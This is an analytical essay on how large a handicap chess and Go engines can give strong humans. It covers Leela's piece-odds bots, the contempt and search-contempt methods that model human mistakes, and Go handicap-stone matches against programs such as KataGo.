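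Bullet results at queen odds are the hardest to interpret. Between a change of software in November 2024 and late January 2025, Leela played 446 games without its queen, at one minute a side, against people with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000. It won 338, drew 50 and lost 58. Kaufman calculates a performance rating of about 3350, roughly the rating of the site's top bullet player. Blass replies that bullet is practically a different game from slow chess because it depends partly on moving a mouse quickly, and he wouldn't be surprised if someone rated 2600 did better than Carlsen at it. Kaufman adds that the best players come out ahead at queen odds once they have an extra minute, or one extra second a move.

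Scores against the odds bots also depend on how a player uses the extra piece. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur with a Lichess rating of 2082, played 14 blitz games at rook odds just after Nakamura did. He closed the position with his pawns, then moved his king back and forth between two squares to draw by repetition. One game lasted 125 moves. He scored 18%, with five draws and nine losses, compared with Nakamura's 32%, although hardly anyone would expect him to score a point against Nakamura.

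### Jerusalem, November 2025

The November event at the Jerusalem club was a stricter test than these matches. The 19 players sat at real boards in one room and entered their moves on a computer, so they could not easily consult an engine. Each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and the organisers paid prizes for draws as well as wins. Uri Blass organised and partly funded the event, as well as an earlier one in which Komodo gave knight odds. Leela still moved at blitz speed, playing up to 12 games at once on a home computer with one high-end graphics card.

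Seventeen of the players began at rook odds. Their ratings ran from 1900 to 2463, and they included two international masters, three FIDE masters and four national masters. The other two were lower rated and received two knights. In the second round, the players who had won at rook odds had to play at knight odds, and one who had lost received two knights. Leela Chess Zero gives these results for the 38 games:

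| Handicap | Games | Leela's wins | Draws | Human wins | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 31 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2321 |
| Rook, titled opponents only | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2417 |
| Two knights | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1743 |
| Knight | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | – |

Only two people, an untitled player rated 2081 and the top-rated international master, beat Leela at rook odds in the first round. Leela beat both at knight odds in the second. Their absence from the second round's rook games may have raised Leela's score in those games slightly, but one player who had lost also left, which would tend to lower it.

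In the five human wins, the player played well and steered towards a simple endgame. One of them had a queen against a rook and still struggled for a long time to win. Leela's 18 wins came from complicated tactics that players of master strength can usually spot with enough time. In a typical human loss, the player's advantage shrank gradually until one serious error made the game close, and smaller errors then decided it.

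Lichess gives each player an accuracy score after a game. Nobody won with a score below 97%, while some players drew with 94% and some lost with 90–92%. Kaufman concludes that winning with an extra rook takes near-perfect play. But 97% is less demanding than it sounds, because Lichess bases accuracy on how much each move reduces a player's winning chances, as estimated by an engine. A player who starts a rook up and keeps a winning position has chances near 100% all game, so small errors hardly lower the score. High accuracy is therefore partly a result of staying ahead, and players probably could not have won many of the lost games just by improving their overall play by a few percentage points.

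Leela performed about 100 points better against titled players than against the whole field. Kaufman attributes this to the bot's settings, which assume an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. If the opening goes well for the human, Leela often allows an early repetition. Weaker players take the draw, but stronger ones play on and may lose.

Leela's low performance rating when giving two knights is based on five games, three of them against players aged 12 or 13 who were probably much better than their ratings. A computer crash also turned one game into a draw, though the human would probably have lost it. Counting that game as a win for Leela raises its performance rating to 1813. Kaufman thinks Leela would score evenly at this handicap against established adults rated around 2000.

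From the event he estimated the FIDE rating at which a player would have an even match at 90+30:

- about 2400 at rook odds, the standard of an international master
- about 2600 at knight odds, the standard of a strong grandmaster

He adds about 100 points to each if the pieces behind the pawns start in shuffled positions, and another 100 if the time control is 45+30.

The rook figure is higher than the overall performance of 2321, which is reasonable because the field was young and its ratings lagged behind its strength. The knight figure has weaker support. At classical speed, it is based on the two games in Jerusalem and the Benjamin match, in which Leela performed at about 2430 before the project improved its search. But the 200-point gap between the two figures agrees with the difference in Nakamura's blitz matches.

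### Prize challenges in 2026

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave odds of a queen for a knight. Entrants had to have an established Lichess blitz rating above 2500 and play the games within 16 hours. He added a second per move to the time control because, after 300 games at the original speed, Leela was scoring over 86% against the strongest entrants, who were international masters and a grandmaster.

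Only Xiong won. He lost more games than he won on his first day but finished with 20 points to Leela's 14. The international master Felix Xie came closest to him, with 25–32, and two other international masters scored around 30%. The grandmasters Hovhannes Gabuzyan and Keith Arkell failed at the same speed, and two more failed at the faster one. Xiong credited his win to practice against the queen-odds bots at bullet speed. His score was the best of many attempts, and a player with even chances would do at least as well over 34 games about one time in six. It is therefore stronger evidence that a player rated over 2700 can compete at these odds than that such a player should be expected to win.

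The scoring rules again affected the play, because draws were easy to get but did little to win the prize. Leela usually allowed a repetition when it was still far behind. It often played for closed positions, where a player with a large material advantage couldn't see how to make progress without giving some of it back. Benjamin and Restrepo had used closed positions against Leela for the opposite purpose. Several entrants reached an endgame about a piece ahead of Leela and still failed to win.

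The next challenge, at odds of two knights, opened on 21 March 2026 with the same prize for the first player to reach a plus score with at least ten wins. Kaufman considered the handicap slightly larger than queen for knight and set the time limit at three minutes with no increment. The international master Kacper Drozdowski, rated over 2900 at Lichess blitz, had just beaten the bot convincingly in test games with a one-second increment. Kaufman still expected that only a player of Xiong's class would win the prize. The Leela Chess Zero post with these terms appeared as the challenge opened, so it doesn't include a result.

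In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026), a chess programmer since 1980, objected that blitz proves nothing because players make elementary oversights at that speed, and asked for games of at least 30 minutes. Kaufman answered that titled players won't play long games for modest prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in slow games. He agreed that errors increase at faster time controls, and suggested that a strong grandmaster at 3+1 plays about as well as someone rated 2200 at 30+10. He expected the bots' performance ratings to be several hundred points lower at long time controls.

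Casual games are far more numerous. By December 2024, when Leela Chess Zero published *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), its newest bot, LeelaPieceOdds, was open to challengers on Lichess. A year later the bots had played 1,002,197 games, about 70% of them at queen odds. Players in these games choose their own speed, can leave after a loss or play on when annoyed, and sometimes use an engine. This cheating makes the bots look weaker than they are.

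Most of the figures come from the people who run the bots, including Kaufman, who supplies the computers, chooses the networks and adjusts the settings. The game scores are easy to check because Lichess keeps the games and because Sadler and VnExpress, both outside the project, reported the Navara and Benjamin matches. The break-even ratings are harder to check because they depend on Kaufman's judgement of which players were underrated and how much the software has improved.

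### What thinking time is worth

To compare blitz with classical chess, Kaufman collected 59 games at rook odds, mostly at 3+2, between Leela and identified grandmasters from the world's top 50, whose average rating was 2714. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost nine, for a performance rating of 2909. In Jerusalem its performance rating was 2321, which is 588 points lower, or more than eight skill levels. But the opponents in Jerusalem were also much weaker, and Leela tends to do better against stronger players. Counting only the titled players there reduces the gap to about 490 points.

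Some comparisons avoid that problem by using the same players at two speeds. The table lists them alongside Kaufman's and shows the total time each player gets over a 60-move game, which is five minutes at 3+2 and two hours at 90+30.

| Comparison | Increase in time | Gain for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Liang at knight odds, 14 games | About 3 times | 330 points |
| Nakamura at knight odds, from his 3+2 result to the speed Kaufman thinks would be even, 10+5 | 3 times | 340 points |
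| International masters at rook odds, from about 10% in blitz to about 50% at 15+10, by one developer's guess | 5 times | 380 points |
| Top-50 players at 3+2 and the Jerusalem players at 90+30, rook odds | 24 times | 490–590 points |

The first row depends on few games, and the second and third each include a guess. Still, they all indicate that the first few extra minutes help most. Tripling the time adds over 300 points at the fast end, and the next eightfold increase adds perhaps another 150 to 250. Marco Giorgio, who works on Leela's odds networks, made the guess in the third row in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. Blass, who had found it hard to believe that such players couldn't win at 15+10, listed recent winners at rook odds, including a player rated about 1960 who had won three times at that speed.

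Even the smallest of these gains is larger than the 200-point difference between knight odds and rook odds. By this measure, a player with an extra knight and three times as long to think is better off than one with an extra rook and no extra time.

A player who starts a rook up needs only to avoid spoiling a won position, so they can use extra time to check each move for tactics. Searching deeper can't save Leela from a lost position, but it does help Leela set harder problems for its opponent.

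People have also needed more time to compete as the bots have improved. In February 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gave the project's rook-odds bot an expected FIDE rating between 2300 and 2500 in rapid games. The bot reached the same range in classical games in Jerusalem 21 months later. Giorgio thought in December 2024 that an international master needed about 25 minutes for an even match at rook odds, and Kaufman's estimate a year later implies about two hours, though both figures are rough.

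People close to the bots disagree about how large a handicap engines will eventually overcome. A month before Jerusalem, Blass reported in *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat* that members of the Leela team expected it to beat the best humans in classical games at rook odds one day, although at that time it would have lost to them even at knight odds. Kaufman's break-even ratings are consistent with a loss at knight odds. Under the Elo formula, they imply that a player rated 2800 would score about 76% against Leela without a knight and 91% without a rook.

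Blass guesses that the limit lies between two pawns and a knight, because a top player who scored only half in a first match would learn from it and do better in a second. Navara's preparation and Xiong's recovery after a losing first day support his view that human players adapt. But the bots also improve between matches, and Kaufman expects them to keep gaining much faster than engines do in ordinary chess.

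## How an engine exploits human error from a losing position

The odds bots have improved so quickly largely because their developers changed how the program models its opponent. A normal engine looks for the move that leaves it best off after the strongest reply it can find. This works against any opponent when the game is level. It works badly from a lost position, because the engine finds the way out of every trap it could set and assumes the opponent will find it too.

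One player who practises winning endgames against Stockfish complains that its king often runs to the far side of the board to delay checkmate as long as possible. That makes the win easy, because the king can no longer help the defence.

### An amateur against Stockfish

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tested this informally by playing Stockfish 14 on Lichess with some of the engine's pieces removed. titotal's Lichess ratings are 1200 at blitz and 1600 at rapid, which an online calculator converted to about 1100 on FIDE's scale. Stockfish played at the site's strongest setting, with one second of calculation per move, and titotal puts its rating at 3549. By the Elo formula, titotal would have about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning an even game.

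| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's games | titotal's win rate | Rating that would do as well on even terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 games, one loss | about 90% | about 3900 |
| Two bishops | Loss, win, loss, win | about 50% | about 3549 |
| Rook | About 20 losses before the first draw, then about 30 more games before the first win | about 2% | about 2750 |
| Knight | A few games, all lost | – | – |

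titotal avoided obvious blunders and traded pieces at every opportunity. By textbook values, a side with all its pieces has 39 points against 30 for a side without its queen, which is 30% more. If the players trade off all the bishops and knights, the totals fall to 27 and 18, and the advantage grows to 50%. Trades also leave the engine with fewer pieces to set traps with. Giving Stockfish more time and a deeper search did not help it, and titotal still won easily at queen odds.

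The same method failed at rook odds because titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on level terms until the extra rook came into play, and by then had lost most of the lead. In one game, titotal still had a rook against a knight, plus an extra pawn, but only one rook move kept the advantage, and titotal chose another. Stockfish drove the king onto a bad square with a knight check, then attacked the king and the rook together with its bishop. By textbook values, two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook, but the Leela team's values for the starting position are 7.0 and 4.6, which fits titotal's results better.

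Chess players who read the account objected that Stockfish was the wrong engine for the test. Its developers tune it for ordinary chess, so it has had little or no training on positions where a queen is missing from the start. It also had no information about its opponent's rating, which was 1100. The experiment therefore puts only a lower limit on what a strong player could do against titotal at these odds. titotal partly anticipated the objection and wrote that a grandmaster might do better than an engine at this task by choosing traps that suit the opponent. Hikaru Nakamura did something similar in fast online games, giving away his queen in every game and still climbing to about 2500 on Chess.com.

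### Safe play and exploitative play

Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain Leela's strange-looking moves in odds games. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time will break even on average against anyone, even an opponent who always plays rock. To beat that opponent, a player has to play paper, but one who keeps playing paper will lose to anyone who notices. Stockfish plays like the random player, choosing moves that no opponent can punish, while the odds bots play moves that a strong engine could punish but most people won't.

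In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues measured how well each style scores. They collected 43 programs from two competitions held in the early 2000s and had every pair play matches of 1,000 rounds, scoring a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Random play averaged zero. Always playing rock averaged −610, and one program beat it in all 1,000 rounds. The best program, Greenberg, averaged +288, and no other program beat it by more than about four points a match.

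Greenberg extends an earlier winner, Iocaine Powder, which keeps several predictions of the opponent's next move, including some for opponents trying to outguess it. It plays whichever strategy would have done best so far, and one of its predictors is a random guess. This lets it exploit predictable opponents without becoming very predictable itself. Predictions are less accurate for unfamiliar opponents. When Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network on games between 30 of the programs, it predicted 69% of moves in those games but only 56% in games between the other 13. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

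In rock-paper-scissors, a player who stops choosing at random gives up a guaranteed even result on average. A chess engine that starts a queen down would lose to a perfect opponent anyway, so an unsound trap can't make its result against that opponent worse. Against an imperfect opponent, the trap can still be a mistake if patient defence would have given that opponent more chances to go wrong. To choose between them, the engine needs a model of the errors its opponent is likely to make.

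### Contempt

The Leela team began with contempt, a setting that makes an engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. Since 2019, Leela's network has estimated the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, the user enters a rating, which sets the expected accuracy of play, and the rating gap between the two sides. The program then converts its estimates into the chances for those two players. The grandmaster Sadler, in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, describes using the setting as telling Leela that the opponent is rated 400 points lower and asking for openings with the best winning chances.

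A simplified curve shows why this helps a side that is losing. Let x be the lead in pawns and w a measure of how much the players' errors blur the result:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − x)/w))

chance of losing = 1 / (1 + e^((1 + x)/w))

All other games are draws. With w at 0.2, the curve matches the winning and drawing chances given earlier for Stockfish. A side three pawns behind has an expected score of 0.002%, and a side 3.5 pawns behind has 0.0002%. Both positions look hopeless, so a search has almost no basis for choosing between them. If the opponent is so much weaker that the difference in skill is worth 2.5 pawns, and errors raise w to 1, the expected scores become 40% and 31%, and the choice matters again. The 2.5 pawns and the w of 1 are invented round numbers, and Leela's own conversion is more elaborate.

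Contempt changes only Leela's estimate of the result. It doesn't weaken the search, so Leela still finds tactics far beyond the level the user entered. The first odds bot, which gave a knight, used ratings of 3300 for Leela and 2800 for the human, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023). Four months earlier, the team had suggested a gap of only 250 points for knight odds.

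At queen odds, the contempt-only bot was much stronger than Stockfish. In early 2024, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated that it performed at about 1800 in rapid games on Lichess at those odds. The Elo formula gives a 1600-rated player like titotal an expected score of 24% against a bot of that strength, whereas titotal won about 90% of games against Stockfish. The comparison is rough because titotal doesn't mention playing with a clock, and unlimited time would help the human.

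Contempt changes how Leela judges the positions it reaches but not which moves the network first suggests, so the team recommended examining at least 10,000 positions to let the search move away from those suggestions. The network had learned from games with normal starting positions, and its play got worse quickly as more pieces were removed, especially bishops. The Leela Chess Zero team reported that the network seemed to "hallucinate" missing bishops back onto the board and neglected the weak pawns they could no longer protect. The best contempt settings for large handicaps were close to those for a single knight, so the team concluded that contempt helped mainly by producing reasonable opening moves and avoiding forced exchanges.

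### Networks trained on odds games

The second change was to train the network on odds games. In these games a Leela configuration starts without a piece and plays against another network that imitates strong human play, as Marcogio9 describes for knight odds. According to Kaufman in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the first human-like opponents included versions of Maia, a family of networks trained on human games to predict the move a person of a given rating would play. Developers on the project later made their own human-like opponents.

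Kolby Mcgowan, one of those developers, explains in the same thread that the two sides never switch colours during training. The network learns to play from behind as White and to play like a human as Black. When it searches a position, the first moves it suggests for Black are ones a person would likely make, which helps it find lines where people go wrong. For Leela to give odds as Black, the developers need a special version of the program that swaps the colours before it runs the network.

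The developers started from an existing strong network, so they trained with about 100,000 games at first and later up to 500,000, rather than the millions needed to train one from nothing. Kaufman says the trained networks were much stronger than Leela with contempt alone. The networks also needed to examine fewer positions to choose a sensible move, so one graphics card could run more games at once.

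Leela's odds play improved most at the largest handicaps. In early 2024, with contempt alone, the Leela team's estimates put the bot about 850 rating points lower at queen odds than at rook odds. By December, with a trained network, the team valued a queen at 9.0 points and a rook at 4.6, and estimated that each point of material lowered Leela's performance by roughly 70 rating points, which implies a gap of about 310. Titotal's figures for Stockfish give a gap of 1150, though this rests on one win in about 50 games at rook odds. The three estimates use different rating pools and opponents, but the order of the gaps is probably right.

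### Search-contempt

Even with a suitable network, Leela played worse at odds if it thought for too long. To choose a move, it builds a tree of possible continuations and adds one position at a time. From each position already in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

until it reaches a new position. Q is the move's average result so far for the side to move, P is the network's first estimate of how promising the move is, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of tries for all moves from that position. The constant c sets the weight of the second term. At first the second term dominates, so the search tries the moves that the network suggests. As n grows, the term shrinks and the search concentrates on the moves with the best results.

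Leela does this for both sides. After a few dozen tries, the opponent in the search tree mostly plays the network's suggestions, which look like human moves, but after thousands it has found the way out of every trap. The traps then score no better than quiet moves, so Leela stops choosing them.

Joshi (2025) reports in *Search-contempt* that ordinary search worked best at about 800 positions a move for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. The first odds bot ran on a laptop and could examine about 25,000 positions a second, so to play its best at queen odds it had to stop after about a thirtieth of a second. The project also limited Leela to 20,000 positions a move against Joel Benjamin because searching further made its play worse.

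Joshi's method changes only what happens on the opponent's turns:

1. On Leela's own turns, the search uses the formula above throughout.
2. On the opponent's turns, it uses the same formula until the position has had a fixed number of visits. The instructions for Joshi's code, in a copy on Ecosyste.ms, set this limit at 28 for queen odds.
3. It then freezes the number of tries each reply has had. From that point on, it picks the opponent's replies at random in proportion to those numbers, however good or bad they turn out to be.

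Suppose Leela is considering a trap, and after 28 visits the search has tried a natural capture 20 times, a retreat six times and the only good reply twice. If Leela's expected score is 60% after the capture, 30% after the retreat and 2% after the good reply, search-contempt values the trap at 0.71 × 60 + 0.21 × 30 + 0.07 × 2, or about 49%. Ordinary search would keep shifting visits to the good reply until the trap's value fell towards 2%. If a quiet alternative has an expected score of 10% against any reply, ordinary search would choose it, while search-contempt would set the trap.

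Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions examined per move | Ordinary search, wins | Search-contempt, wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, searching more positions helped up to 800 because Leela's own moves improved. Beyond that, the simulated opponent improved too, and Leela rejected lines that would have worked against the real opponent. With search-contempt, the simulated opponent stays as weak as it was after its first few visits, so all the extra search goes toward finding better moves against it.

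If the percentages are scores, search-contempt added about 110 rating points at 100 positions, 160 at 800 and 450 at 20,000. Joshi doesn't name the opponent or give the number of games. The gain against people was smaller, about 150 points for the Leela bots online. That estimate comes from the method's inventor, but Kaufman, who tests changes before they go into the bots, also calls the gain a major boost. He dates it to late February 2025, a month after the matches against Benjamin and Caruana.

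Together, the three changes produce a style that counters titotal's approach. Leela avoids exchanges even when it has to retreat a piece to a worse square, and it chooses pawn structures that few people have experience with. One member of Kaufman's thread has played about 1,400 games against the queen-odds bot, many of them very fast, and won about a fifth. He describes pawn storms that are dangerous even without a queen, and traps that turn a won endgame into a draw by stalemate.

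### When the model of the opponent is wrong

An engine that relies on its opponent's errors plays bad moves when the opponent doesn't make them. Joshi gives an example from an ordinary game the program played against itself with a limit of five visits. A rook move would have kept the position level, but the program pushed a pawn because the network rated the resulting position as even, at 0.004 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The true value was about −0.82, and by the next move the network's own estimate had fallen to −0.34. The pawn move works only against an opponent who misjudges the position in the same way.

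A gamble like this makes sense from a lost position but is a blunder from a level one. When Joshi had copies of the program play each other, most games ended in draws if the limit was too high to have any effect. At a limit of one visit, decisive games outnumbered draws by more than 2.5 to one, because both sides made worse moves to provoke errors. The Leela team has since allowed the odds bots to examine more positions once the game is no longer lost. Mcgowan describes another correction, which uses ordinary search to prevent most of the blunders but gives a growing share of the work to sampling from the frozen replies as the search goes on. Even so, he says, the search "eventually refutes itself" and stops trying tricks. One idea, borrowed from the programs that beat KataGo, is to let the imagined human search separately in each position, without access to everything Leela has found.

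Contempt settings can also be based on the wrong skill gap. The first version of Leela's contempt used a rating model based on games between engines, which is inaccurate for players rated below about 2800. To simulate a player rated 2700 against one rated 2300, the user had to enter 2750 and 2550, according to Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024). Entering the real ratings made the program overestimate the gap and suggest riskier play than the real gap justified. Sadler made a series of videos on openings with these settings. The Leela team describes the lines at more extreme settings as interesting but not necessarily sound at the highest level.

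An engine also loses points when its settings overestimate the opponent. According to Leela Chess Zero, this is why the odds bots often concede early draws to weaker players. Against someone 200 rating points weaker than the settings assume, Leela would score about 76% on average, so a draw gives up about a quarter of a point. Leela has a setting that lowers the value of a draw, but using it would make Leela avoid draws against strong players that it should accept.

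In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) tested Maia-3, the most accurate network of its kind, on blitz games by people rated above 3000 on Lichess. Its first choice matched the move played 60% of the time. Adding Stockfish's evaluations of the 16 moves that Maia-3 considered most likely raised this to 66%. Information about the individual player's style added only 0.2 percentage points, so most of what the program could learn about a player was already in their rating. The human's move was among Maia-3's 16 candidates 99.7% of the time, which favours a method like Joshi's that considers a spread of likely replies instead of predicting only one.

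The improvement was largest when Maia-3's top move had a tactical flaw and the human avoided it. Strong players calculate as well as recognise patterns, so a model based on a network's predictions without search will underestimate them. They can calculate more with more time, which is probably one reason Leela's results at odds get worse in slower games.

People also learn between games. The forum member who kept falling for stalemate tricks says he now watches for them and has "improved dramatically". Leela's network stays the same until the developers train a new one, and the rook-odds bot that played in Jerusalem used a year-old network.

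Strength on even terms is therefore a poor guide to how large a handicap an engine can give. Regan estimates that each doubling of the positions examined adds 30 rating points, so examining 20,000 positions a move instead of 800 should make an engine about 140 points stronger in ordinary chess. At queen odds in Joshi's test, the same increase made Leela about 80 points weaker with ordinary search but about 200 points stronger with search-contempt. The largest handicap an engine can give depends on its model of the opponent as well as its strength, so a handicap's rating value measured with an engine like Stockfish is too high for an engine that models human mistakes.

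## Handicap stones in Go and missing pieces in shogi

Chess players largely stopped giving odds once they had ratings, so the modern evidence on missing pieces in chess comes mostly from a few engines and the people who run them. Go and shogi players kept their handicaps and still tie them to ranks. In Go, one rank is supposed to equal one stone. A 2 dan player gives a 1 kyu player two stones and a 5 kyu player six, and each side should then win about half the games. Go players traditionally treat an amateur 7 dan as equal in strength to a new professional, which fixes the top of the scale.

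### Why the first stone counts for half

Go players score roughly one point for each intersection they control at the end of the game. Because Black's first move is an advantage, White receives extra points called komi, usually 6.5 under Japanese and Korean rules and 7.5 under Chinese rules. In professional games Black wins slightly more than half the time at 6.5 and slightly less than half at 7.5, so the first move must be worth about 7 points.

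A stone is worth about twice komi. If a fair komi is 6.5 points, Black is 6.5 points ahead before komi when moving first on an empty board. If Black passes, White moves first on an empty board and is 6.5 points ahead instead. Passing therefore loses Black 13 points, which is the value of one extra move, or one extra stone.

In a one-stone handicap, Black moves first and White gets only half a point of komi, to prevent ties. Black's advantage is 6.5 points, or half a stone. In a two-stone handicap, Black has two stones on the board and White moves next, as if White had passed once, so Black's advantage is 6.5 + 13 = 19.5 points. A handicap of H stones is worth 13 × (H − 0.5) points. The European Go Federation's rating system subtracts half a stone from every handicap for the same reason.

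Nordic Go Dojo's *Table* points out that handicaps therefore don't add up. Suppose Anna and Ben are even when Anna gives Ben one stone, and Ben and Carl are even when Ben gives Carl one stone. Anna is then 13 points better than Carl, but two stones would give Carl 19.5 points.

If each rank stands for a full 13 points, one stone per rank always leaves the weaker player half a stone short. Sensei's Library's *Forum for Tournament Simulation*, which describes an analysis of European handicap games from 1996 to 2018, gives Black a 45% chance of winning at full handicap, whatever the ranks. That can't be exactly right at every level if stronger players make better use of half a stone. Under the European Go Federation's current formula, Black would win 47% of games at 20 kyu, 43% at 1 dan and 35% at 7 dan.

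### The rating value of a stone

A stone is worth 13 points of territory at every rank, but its value in rating points rises with rank. Under the older settings listed on the EGF's rating page, the chance of beating someone one rank stronger falls from 37.8% at 20 kyu to 26.9% at 1 dan and 19.3% at 7 dan. These are parameters of a model, but game results show the same trend. A poster in the forum thread *Analysis on pro game winning probabilities* (2013) looked up how often European players beat opponents two ranks below them. The third column of the table converts these results into Elo points per rank, and the last column gives the corresponding values under the formula the federation adopted in 2021.

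| Stronger player | Wins against a player two ranks lower | Elo points per rank, from results | Elo points per rank, 2021 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kyu | 60.0% | 35 | 55 |
| 5 kyu | 61.8% | 42 | 68 |
| 1 dan | 66.7% | 60 | 94 |
| 7 dan | 92.5% | 218 | 175 |

The results probably understate the value of a rank among weaker players. Many of them hold a rank that doesn't match their strength, and *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (Labelle, 2016) explains that such errors pull the measured winning rates towards 50%. Labelle also thinks the rating systems of the European and American federations fit reality badly. The American system used a constant of about 270 Elo points per stone, which he considers far too high for weak players.

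Labelle collected other estimates. The point awards on one Go server, where the median player is about 4 kyu, imply about 50 Elo points per stone. According to a talk on AlphaGo, a player who is one stone stronger wins about 75% of the time, which is a difference of 191 points. For professionals, he started from statistics in which one point of komi changes Black's winning rate by 3.1 percentage points, or about 21.6 Elo points. Multiplying by 14, the value of a stone in points of territory, gives 302 Elo points per stone. Labelle calls this a "bold extrapolation", since it assumes that the fourteenth point is worth as much as the first.

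Professionals rarely give each other stones, so there is little direct evidence to check it against. The poster who compiled the European figures also tried to calculate a one-stone advantage from 60,000 professional games and got a 95.6% chance of winning, which he refused to believe. Another member asked what a one-stone difference between professionals would even mean.

In the random-walk model, a handicap stone is worth more between stronger players because their mistakes are smaller. Beginners can lose dozens of points in a single mistake, so a 13-point lead often disappears by accident. Professionals lose far fewer points per move, so the same lead is much more likely to last. Measured in skill levels of 70.4 Elo points, a stone is worth about half a level at 9 kyu, three at 7 dan and perhaps four among professionals.

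### Programs that give stones to professionals

Until about ten years ago, people gave handicap stones to Go programs. In 1995 the program HandTalk received 13 stones from three trainee professionals who had encountered it only once before, and beat two of them, according to computer-go.info. The site warns that such results depend on how well the person knows the program, because someone who keeps playing the same program can improve by nine stones or more by learning its weaknesses. In 2016 the program Zen beat the professional Yoko Takemiya with a two-stone handicap. Uberdude describes this in *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* as a first for a program on sale to the public.

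By then AlphaGo had overtaken the best humans, and the handicaps soon changed direction.

| Date | Program | Human | Stones for the human | Human's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Fine Art | Ke Jie | 2 | Lost |
| December 2019 | HanDol | Lee Sedol | 2, then none, then 2 | Won, lost, lost |
| April 2026 | GreenSpot | Seven professionals, one game each | 3 to 6 | Four wins, three losses |
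| July 2026 | KataGo | Shin Jin-seo | 2 | Lost, won, won |

Fine Art belongs to the Chinese company Tencent, and Ke was China's leading player when he lost to it. Lee played his last match before retirement against HanDol, a Korean program. He won the first game, and the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol drops to AI player in final career match* (2020) reports that HanDol then beat him in an even game and won the deciding game in 181 moves.

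Informal games against KataGo had similar results. A poster in the forum thread *Have the new AI-inspired patterns influenced the way handicap games are played?* links to videos in which the professional Yoonyoung Kim played mainly with three handicap stones and lost every game. Choi Cheolhan, another professional, won a game with two.

The GreenSpot test is the only one of these events that varied the handicap systematically. Code Name: BlueSpot Operations' *Beyond AlphaGo, Can AI Earn Trust Even in Human Context?* (2026) sets out the rules. The organisers invited professionals ranked roughly 313th to 446th in the world and moved the handicap up or down by one stone after each game. Each player had five minutes plus three periods of 30 seconds, and the program ran on a single graphics card. Afterwards xela (2026), in *Code Name*, counted the results from the public game records:

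- at six stones, the professionals won both games
- at five stones, they won one of three
- at four stones, they won the only game
- at three stones, the professional lost on time

If the organisers followed their own rule, only one order of games fits this tally. The test started at five stones and went back and forth between five and six before the professionals won three in a row and brought the handicap down to three. The handicap that makes fast games even for these players is therefore around four or five stones, but seven games, each with a different player, are too few to settle it more precisely.

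Shin's match against KataGo had much longer time limits. He had five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose two stones himself because he thought three would make him the favourite. KataGo estimated that two stones gave him an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning.

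In the first game, KataGo's second move was an approach from an unusual distance. Shin told reporters that the move may have lost KataGo about one point but had made a month of preparation useless. His estimated chance of winning stayed near 99% until about move 70, and KataGo took the lead at move 102, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고보다 센 AI 잡은 ‘신’의 한 수…“변칙수 안 나와 다행*. He resigned after 245 moves, 28.8 points behind.

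For the second game, Shin changed his opening to a long sequence that professionals have studied since AlphaGo made it popular. It took 53 moves and settled about a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room for complications, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. Settling the board helps a Go player with a handicap lead in the same way that trading pieces helps a chess player with an extra rook. Shin won by 4.5 points, so KataGo had recovered 14 of the 18.5. In the third game it recovered only seven, and he won by 11.5. He said he had completely abandoned his own style to play defensively, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI로 AI 잡았다… 승률 99% 끝까지 지킨 ‘신공지능’* (2026).

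The 99% estimate assumes that something like KataGo takes over Shin's side. A 99% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of about 800 Elo points, so two stones are worth at least that much between two copies of KataGo. By Labelle's figure for professionals, 18.5 points of territory are worth only about 400 Elo points. Similarly, in chess, a missing knight was a much bigger handicap for Komodo against a copy of itself than against unrelated engines.

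### How many stones top professionals need

Shin needs about two stones against KataGo in slow games, but his two wins in three games are weak evidence, since a player with even chances would win at least two of three half the time. He told The Korea Times that he wasn't confident he would beat KataGo consistently at two stones, and he had never beaten a program of similar strength in practice at that handicap.

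Other professionals need more stones than Shin. KataGo had won nearly every practice game at two stones, few professionals held out at three, and some lost even at four, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun and Seoul Shinmun's *역시 ‘신공지능’! 최강 바둑 인공지능 꺾었다* (2026). Three stones is therefore a reasonable estimate for most leading players in slow games, and four or five for ordinary professionals in fast games. Before the match, some analysts had suggested that even a top player might need six, but Shin's result makes that very unlikely for him.

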